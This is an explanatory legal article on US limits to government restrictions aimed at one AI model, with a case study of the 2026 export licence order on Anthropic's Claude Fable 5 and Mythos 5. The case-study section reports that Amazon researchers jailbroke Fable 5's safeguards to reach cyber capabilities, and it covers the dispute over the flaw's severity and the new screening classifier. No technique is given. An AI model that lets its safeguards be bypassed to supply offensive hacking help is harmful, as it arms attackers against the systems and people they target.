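# Legal limits on US government restrictions aimed at a single AI model

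## Restrictions on one AI model and the legal tests they face

The US federal government can restrict an AI model in much the same ways as it restricts other products. It can decline to buy the model, exclude the developer from government supply chains, require a licence to export the model, or pass a law against it. Most rules of this kind cover a category of goods. A model-specific restriction is a government order or law that limits the use, sale or export of one named AI model or of one developer's models. In 2026 federal officials imposed two such restrictions on Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In February and March the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Claude as a risk to its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department required an export licence for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Neither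 restriction covered comparable models from other developers.

American courts have no general fairness test for government action, so a developer or customer who sues over a restriction on one model needs more than the complaint that rivals with much the same abilities were left alone. A judge will ask which power the official used, whether Congress granted it, what reasons the official gave at the time, and whether the evidence supports them. The judge may also ask whether the restriction punishes someone for speaking. An unrestricted rival (a comparator) matters mostly as evidence on those questions. If every model of a certain kind carries the stated danger, the danger alone does not explain an order against one of them. The government may still have a good answer, for instance that its evidence concerns only that model, or that it has to start somewhere.

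### Four levers and where they lead

The mildest restriction is refusing to buy the model. An agency chooses its vendors much as any large customer does, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated that freedom as undisputed in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). A company that loses a contract can bring a bid protest, a suit in the Court of Federal Claims over how the agency ran the competition, but a developer that never bid has little basis for one. These suits are hard to win. Judges rely on the agency's own record, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual*, the protester must show a "substantial chance" of winning the contract if the agency had made no errors. Under the U.S. Code (2010), judges must also give "due regard" to national defense and national security.

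Excluding a supplier goes further, because it also stops contractors from building the supplier's product into what they sell to the agency. It requires a finding of supply chain risk, meaning roughly that someone might sabotage or manipulate the product. Two statutes grant this power. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Defense Department's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. It defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Section 4713 of Title 41 dates from 2018 and covers federal agencies more generally. Its definition, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit set out in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary" and includes manipulation as well as sabotage.

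Under either statute, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision, though the agency head can postpone both for an urgent national security interest. Section 3252 requires neither. Instead, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they were inadequate.

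The third type of restriction is an export licence requirement. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which states that the company now needs a licence for a given product. The requirement may also apply within the United States, because the law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as a "deemed export".

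Last, Congress can pass a law that names a product, without having to compile a record or explain its reasons. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, which it will not do for agency actions.

The choice of lever decides where the developer can sue and on what grounds.

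| Lever | Where a challenge goes | What the court can examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal to buy | Court of Federal Claims, as a bid protest | The agency's record, and whether its errors cost the bidder a real chance |
| Exclusion under section 3252 | Federal district court, under the APA | Authority, procedure and reasons, plus constitutional claims |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Straight to the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice | Much the same grounds, which Congress wrote into a separate statute |
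| Export licence requirement | District court, largely outside the APA | Constitutional claims and ultra vires review |
| Act of Congress | District court, unless the act picks another | Constitutional claims only |

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Its section 706, *Scope of review*, directs courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary, unconstitutional or beyond the agency's statutory power. Section 706 covers section 3252 cases, but in *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), a standard contracting provision, the Defense Department warns bidders that when it uses section 3252 to limit disclosure of information, its actions under that authority cannot be reviewed in bid protests or in federal court.

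Congress created a separate review process for section 4713. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction, subject only to Supreme Court review, and bars every other form of review. A developer restricted under both statutes therefore has to challenge the restrictions in two courts at once. Anthropic had to do this in 2026, and the two courts reached opposite results.

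Export orders differ from other restrictions because Congress exempted export-control functions from most of the APA, with narrow exceptions, in 50 U.S.C. § 4821 (2024). The exemption covers public notice and comment on new rules and the whole chapter on judicial review. A developer can still bring constitutional claims and ask for ultra vires review, a narrow inquiry into whether an official plainly exceeded their statutory power, which is available without the APA.

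### What an agency has to show

An agency has only the powers that Congress or the Constitution gives it. If a statute lets an official remove a supplier only from weapons-control computers, the official cannot use it to ban the supplier from a housing agency's office software. Judges interpret the statute themselves and give little deference to the agency's reading, but they defer more to its policy choices.

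This more deferential review is called arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a genuine, reasoned explanation. The standard statement comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to use detachable belts, so the regulators, concluding that many motorists would detach them, scrapped the whole requirement. They never discussed requiring airbags alone, although they still thought airbags worked. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary. The justices wrote that an agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that goes against its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to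 be attributed to expertise.

An agency that restricts one AI model over a risk its own testers have found in five others, and writes nothing about those five, has probably ignored an important aspect of the problem. But *State Farm* also leaves agencies considerable leeway. They need not consider every conceivable alternative, and they may act on inconclusive data if they explain what evidence there is and how it leads to the decision. Merely reciting "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. Because the dangers of AI models are often hard to measure, this part of the opinion may matter more to a model-specific restriction than the part about airbags.

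The explanation also has to be the one the agency gave when it acted. The U.S. Supreme Court laid down this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission had singled out the managers of a utility company, who bought preferred shares while it was considering plans to reorganise the company. It let about 6,000 other preferred shareholders convert their stock but refused the managers, even though it agreed that they had bought honestly and at a fair price. It based the refusal on principles that it wrongly believed courts had already established. The Commission's lawyers offered the Court a better argument, drawn from the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not uphold the order on that ground. Government lawyers therefore cannot defend a restriction on one AI model with a comparison to rival models that they worked out only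 after the lawsuit was filed.

Sometimes the reason an agency gives at the time is adequate on its face but is not the real one, which lawyers call pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the Commerce Secretary's decision to ask about citizenship on the census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court held that the evidence before him reasonably supported the choice, but it sent the decision back because the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived". The record showed that he had wanted the question from about his first week in office, and that his staff had looked for an agency willing to request it.

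This claim is hard to win. The justices stressed that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones, that politics may influence a decision without invalidating it, and that a court may look behind the official record only on a strong showing of bad faith. In the 2019 census case, the parties had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record, and the challengers won because nothing in the record indicated that the official reason had played a role in the decision. Justice Thomas, writing for three justices who disagreed with that ruling, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency action for pretext, and that opponents of almost any policy can allege hidden motives. His concern has some force for AI policy, where officials and companies argue in public and hostile remarks are easy to find.

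A successful challenge on any of these grounds may not lift the restriction permanently. After *Chenery*, the Commission reached the same result on its own reasoning, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. A court can also leave a flawed order in force while the agency fixes it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that judges make this choice by weighing how serious the errors are against the disruption that cancelling the order would cause.

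### Constitutional limits

The Constitution applies whichever lever the government pulls, although some of its limits fit certain levers better than others.

Due process under the Fifth Amendment concerns notice and a chance to respond. A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the procedure the government used, and the burden of doing more. The plaintiff first needs a protected interest, and under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to reputation qualifies only when the government also takes away a legal right or status. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the example of *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), where officials publicly posted the names of excessive drinkers and the law barred anyone from selling them liquor. For a company, losing the right to compete for government contracts can meet the requirement of a lost right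 or status. Real urgency can justify acting first and hearing objections later, as when the government freezes a terrorism suspect's assets before the suspect can move them.

In a First Amendment retaliation claim, the plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it *would* have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have. A rubbish haulier can therefore sue a county that drops him for criticising the county board, even though the county was free to hire someone else. Judges give the government much more latitude when it acts as a buyer, weighing its needs as a contracting party against the speech, than when it regulates the public at large. A quiet decision not to renew a contract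 is thus easier to defend than a ban on other companies' dealings with the same developer.

A developer whose model is the only one restricted could bring an equal protection claim, but it would usually be weak. In this kind of claim, called a class-of-one claim, a party argues that the government treated it differently from similar parties without a rational reason. For example, a town might demand a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner and 15 feet from everyone else on the street. Almost any rational reason defeats the claim, including one that the government's lawyers think of later. The APA's like-cases rule, which requires an agency to treat similar cases alike or explain the difference, gives the developer a stronger argument.

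The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named or identifiable party without a trial. A statute that declared three named officials disloyal and cut off their pay for life would be one. Congress may burden a specific firm by name for a preventive purpose, so the parties in such cases mostly argue over whether the burden amounts to punishment. The clause restrains legislatures, so it matters mainly for the fourth lever.

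### Deference on national security

The government will cite national security for nearly every restriction on a single model, and judges give that rationale extra weight. Officials see intelligence that courts do not, and the Constitution gives defense and foreign affairs mainly to Congress and the president. These cases also often depend on predictions, such as whether a supplier would interfere with its product or a foreign buyer would misuse it. Judges have no special skill at making such predictions, and a wrong one could do serious harm. In a few areas, courts almost entirely decline to review the government's decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court has listed an intelligence agency's decision to fire an employee in the interest of national security as one of them.

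This deference covers the official's judgement about facts and risks. It does not expand the official's powers under the statute, excuse skipping a step that Congress required, supply a reason the official never gave, or settle constitutional claims. The Supreme Court wrote in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

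A developer's ability to use these limits depends partly on what evidence it can see. In section 4713 cases, the U.S. Code allows the government to submit classified material under seal to the judges alone and forbids its release to the company. The D.C. Circuit can uphold an exclusion based on that material, so a developer may lose because of evidence it never had a chance to answer.

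## The June 2026 export licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The Department dropped the requirement 18 days later.

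### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A Reuters report, published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), goes further, citing a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

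On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, or found a way past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", but was given no details of the threat.

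Anthropic received the is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes it: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic needed the licence before any export or transfer of the models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions covered: sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within one, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last category included releases to some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil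 penalties for breaches. The restriction came from this letter, not an executive order; President Trump's 2 June order on AI set up a voluntary scheme.

The letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restriction, and on Monday Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that organisations named in an annex could now use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic,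 according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, still required a licence.

Lutnick's third letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the commitments he cited from Anthropic, which were to find and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with officials on standards and protocols for releasing its present and later models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define criteria for doing so or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. In a post on X, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote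 that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", wording that fits a licensing scheme better than a voluntary one.

Anthropic described its side of the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

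### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. He considered any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon serious, and said Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's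 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also blamed the company's response to the warning.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Two weeks later it reported supporting tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

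Anthropic said it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak can get some of these requests through without reaching anything dangerous, and it said all the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 were of this kind. It also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, new releases would stop across the industry.

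Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn on Friday and that Anthropic kept it running until the letter came. They disagree about how much the company had learned by then and how bad the flaw was. Most of the public evidence about the flaw's severity comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

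In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he credited such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible, because a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a flaw worth fixing. But if the centre held that view on 12 June, it is harder to see why officials could not wait a few days for a patch.

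### Why Anthropic and not its rivals

An unnamed administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. According to Bloomberg's story in News Times, the letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, beyond citing laws about technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use.

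As far as the public record shows, the government did not send OpenAI a similar order in June, but it did influence the company's next release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler later said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary scheme. So there is some evidence that officials meant the bar to apply to everyone, though they had not published it and had compelled only one developer.

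Anthropic and the officials were also comparing different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had extracted from Fable 5 with what rival models will do without a jailbreak. The officials compared the full capabilities of Mythos with those of its rivals. Anthropic agrees that Mythos is ahead there, describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a jailbreak could expose more dangerous capabilities than a jailbreak of a weaker model would. This is probably the best reason for treating Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5.

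The argument has two weak points. First, if Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak produced only what GPT-5.5 already provides, which is weak evidence that the safeguards would fail to block anything worse. Second, a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain a licence requirement for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Another reported motive would explain that requirement better. According to Tom's Hardware, a source told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

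In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer writes that a government can control a model either because it adds to what an adversary could already do or because it has a dangerous capability, regardless of who else has it. Anthropic's defence assumes the first approach. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second too quickly, since nobody can recall a capability after it has spread, and proof that a model adds something new may come too late. The second approach is also much easier to administer, he notes. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive, so this approach calls for controls on many models and does not fit an order against one developer well.

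On 18 June four members of the House asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the Department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Others suspected that a grudge was behind the order, since the Pentagon had excluded Claude a few months earlier. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut that denial by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

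### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

Section 4817 deals with "emerging and foundational technologies" in two stages. Under subsection (a), the president must run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify which of these technologies are essential to national security. The Defense, Energy and State Departments take part and must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must also include a notice and comment period.

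Subsection (b)(1) requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary can publish regulations or use interim controls, and the statute's example of an interim control is telling a company that it needs an export licence. Congress therefore expressly approved is-informed letters as a way to control technology that the interagency process has already identified. On the plain wording, "interim" refers to the period between identifying a technology and writing full regulations for it, so identification must still come first.

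The House members asked whether the Department had completed that stage, although they cited the wrong paragraph for it. Kessler came close to answering in July, when he testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none, because is-informed letters do not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments that licence applications do. That may well be right about is-informed letters in general, but section 4817 requires an earlier decision about the technology, whatever the procedure for the letter.

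The Department could reply that the statute requires a comment period at some point in an ongoing process, not for each new technology, and that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for public comments. That is a reasonable reading of the notice requirement, but the Department would still need an interagency finding, made before 12 June, that covered these models or a class that includes them.

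Two further limits in section 4817 have attracted less attention. First, in setting the level of control, the Secretary "shall take into account" the lists of restricted countries and the likely end uses and end users. A single rule for every foreign person shows little sign of this. Second, the Secretary may not use this power over anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" such as publications from economic sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, treats this protection as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack. The regulations do generally lack it, but section 4817 applies it to the section's own controls. It is unsettled whether a model or its answers count as informational materials, and Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, has raised the question in a lawsuit.

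### Military intelligence and a worldwide ban

The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's main body of export rules. It does not depend on the interagency process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows the Bureau to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item covered by the regulations. The Bureau may do this only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea, or with those countries' "military-intelligence end users".

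The regulation defines military-intelligence end users and end uses narrowly. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use means building, operating or maintaining listed military equipment in support of such an organisation. Hacking a foreign bank with Fable 5 would not obviously qualify as a military-intelligence end use. The government has a better argument based on end users, because any use by the GRU would count.

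Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities provide a factual basis for the fear that they could be diverted to foreign military intelligence. The problem is that the order turned a rule about the military intelligence services of about ten countries into a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world, including a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own office. Mayer Brown calls this use of the regulation unprecedented. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Department has normally used is-informed letters for dealings with specific parties, for example to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers that might be involved in weapons programmes.

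The government can answer that diversion, by definition, happens through someone else. A Russian officer who wanted to use Fable 5 would sign up through a third country under a false name, so a rule that applied only to Russia would not stop him. Section 744.22(b) also does not require the licensed exports to be going to a listed country. This is a decent argument for covering more than the listed countries, and perhaps for identity checks on all users abroad, but a weaker one for covering known employees of Anthropic or the staff of an allied government. The rest of the regulation also suggests that its drafters intended a narrower rule. An applicant must supply all known information about the military-intelligence use or user concerned, and officials review every application with a presumption of denial. A hospital in Toronto would have had no such information to supply but, on the face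 of the regulation, would still have faced that presumption.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Both grounds also depend on something having been exported. Customers use Fable 5 through a website or a programming interface, sending a prompt to a data centre and getting an answer back. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item. It also includes deemed exports, which apply to technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read) but not to object code (the version that a computer runs).

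In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made the best-known argument that the Department's authority was at least plausible. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He distinguished three things the Department might be controlling: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, in a rule that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind. But the weights of Fable 5 stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would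 therefore affect only foreign employees with access to them, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw. The Department seems to have noticed this too, and on 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement. It thus gave up the part of the order with the strongest legal basis before most of the rest. Even that basis is uncertain, because computers run weights and a court might compare them to object code.

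A model's outputs do reach users abroad. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so Rozenshtein argued that an answer which helps someone build or operate controlled hacking software could itself be controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review essay, whose author had read the published letter, replies that Lutnick did not order controls on outputs. He named the two models and never identified the controlled items that their answers would help to develop. Mayer Brown makes the same objection, and adds that the regulations use the word "required" where the statute uses "necessary". Rozenshtein's theory would also justify requiring a licence only for some outputs, such as exploit code, and not for harmless ones, such as a translated menu. He recognised this, and concluded that a ban on all foreign access could be lawful only as a precaution,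 on the assumption that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. On that view, the legality of the order depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

The letter appears to treat access itself as the export, but the Department's past advice weighs against that view. In an opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote that selling computing capacity falls outside the regulations because the provider is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that providers need not ask about their customers' nationality, which is the check that Anthropic could not perform in June 2026. A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with cloud companies' foreign staff. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explained, the Bureau reasoned that a provider is generally not the exporter of data that its customers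 store, so it makes no deemed export when its staff handle that data. The Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software when foreign customers use a seller's software on an American server without downloading it.

These opinions are still on the Bureau's website, and companies have relied on them for years, but they don't settle the matter. The Bureau warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to a different answer, and the customers in that case were running their own programs on rented machines, whereas Anthropic's customers use a model that Anthropic supplies. The 2011 opinion was about customers' data, so it has little bearing on employees who handle Anthropic's own weights. The 2014 opinion is the closest match, since those customers were also using the seller's product remotely, but the Bureau qualified it by saying that "there may be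 export of technology in this context". A government lawyer would quote that line in support of the outputs theory.

The Department could also argue that access is as good as a release because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies by pointing to the exclusion for object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, but the regulations do not treat handing over object code in the United States as a deemed export. The Bureau also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The essay does not discuss the fact that the exclusion appears only in the deemed-export half of the definition, so it helps foreign users in Boston but not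 in Berlin. For users in Berlin, Anthropic would rely on the simpler argument that it has not sent the model anywhere.

Even if access did count as a release, the Department's regulations exempt published software, and the essay suggests that Fable 5 might qualify because it was so widely available. The exemption is an odd fit because Anthropic never published the weights. But if government lawyers argued that prompting Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, they would find it hard to deny that Anthropic had already released it to the general public. This argument would not help Mythos 5, which was available only to a short list of partners.

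In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown's lawyers wrote on 30 June, and they read it as a sign that the Bureau lacks this power now. Rozenshtein also thought the House had acted because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. A pending bill is only modest evidence of what an older law means, since legislators sometimes act just to remove doubt. But together with three opinions from the Bureau, it makes the access theory harder to defend than the other two.

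The Department had a narrower option. The 2009 opinion warned that a separate rule, section 744.6, restricts services as well as exports if the provider knows they will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* added licence requirements for Americans' activities in connection with military-intelligence users, and clarified that these can apply even when the items involved fall outside the regulations. An order on that basis would not have needed to call a chat with Fable 5 an export. But it would have had to concern foreign military intelligence, and it would have been very unlikely to lead Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone.

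## Whether a court can review an export order aimed at one model

A judge may never rule on most objections to the June order, because Congress has closed the usual route to court in export cases. Anthropic or a customer could argue that officials overlooked rival models with the same abilities, stretched a regulation beyond its terms and dropped a long-standing position on cloud services without explaining why. These would be ordinary administrative law claims if another department had issued the order.

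### The exclusion from the APA

Under section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, with two exceptions, "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The excluded parts include sections 701 to 706, the judicial review chapter, which contains the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Even with strong evidence, a developer therefore cannot simply argue under the APA that the Commerce Department restricted its model and spared a comparable one without a good explanation.

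According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 also exempted the Department's decisions from APA review, and no other major export control statute did. There are decent reasons for the exemption, since export decisions often depend on intelligence and a buyer abroad can take delivery while a case is still in court.

The exclusion also changes how judges read the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court relied on section 706 when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Because the exclusion covers section 706, export officials can argue that judges should still defer to their interpretations.

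One of the two exceptions covers civil penalties, which the Department can impose only after a hearing. A developer could in theory ignore an order, wait for a fine and raise its objections then. In a 1993 case involving Iran Air, the D.C. Circuit used the APA to review the Department's strict approach to penalties. But Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties in his letter, and few companies would risk those to get judicial review.

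### Ultra vires review

For most statutory objections, that leaves ultra vires review. Before the APA, courts issued injunctions against officials who acted without legal authority, and they can still do so. Two D.C. Circuit decisions from July 2022 show how little this helps in an export case.

FedEx brought the earlier case. It had twice settled charges that it helped customers export goods without the required licences, paying $370,000 over six alleged violations and later $500,000 over 53. The second set involved aircraft parts and equipment for a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on the Department's list of restricted buyers. FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name matched exactly. FedEx argued that the Department could not hold it liable for aiding a violation it did not know about. It also argued that the judges should apply something close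 to the normal standard of review, since Congress had withdrawn only APA review.

In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), Judge Millett rejected both arguments. A challenger must show that Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review, that no other review procedure exists, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers by violating a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The government did not dispute the first two points, so the court had to decide only the third, which requires more than an ordinary misreading of the law. Congress had banned aiding a violation without requiring knowledge, although it required knowledge or intent in neighbouring provisions. The court had also already accepted strict liability for "causing" a violation, and the judges owed the Department extra deference because the subject was national security.

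FedEx also complained that it had lacked fair notice of the rule. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), the court answered that two earlier settlements had given it ample notice. In a footnote, FedEx argued that the exclusion did not apply because an official who exceeds the statute is not exercising a function "under" it. Millett wrote that this merely repackaged the ultra vires claim, and that FedEx had in any case forfeited the point by raising it only in a footnote. Another challenger could argue the point at length, but Millett's first reason would still weigh against it.

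Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, had a complaint closer to one a developer might bring. In 2020 the Department put it and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List, which bars most American exports to listed companies. The Department cited forced labour, which Changji denied using. Changji mainly argued that Congress had told the Department to list foreign parties for reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and had mentioned human rights only in a separate paragraph.

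In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas found that section 4813(a)(16) authorizes the Secretary to list companies to protect human rights. That section lets the Secretary take any other action needed to carry out the export statute, unless the law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the statute's purposes, and nothing in the statute forbade such listings.

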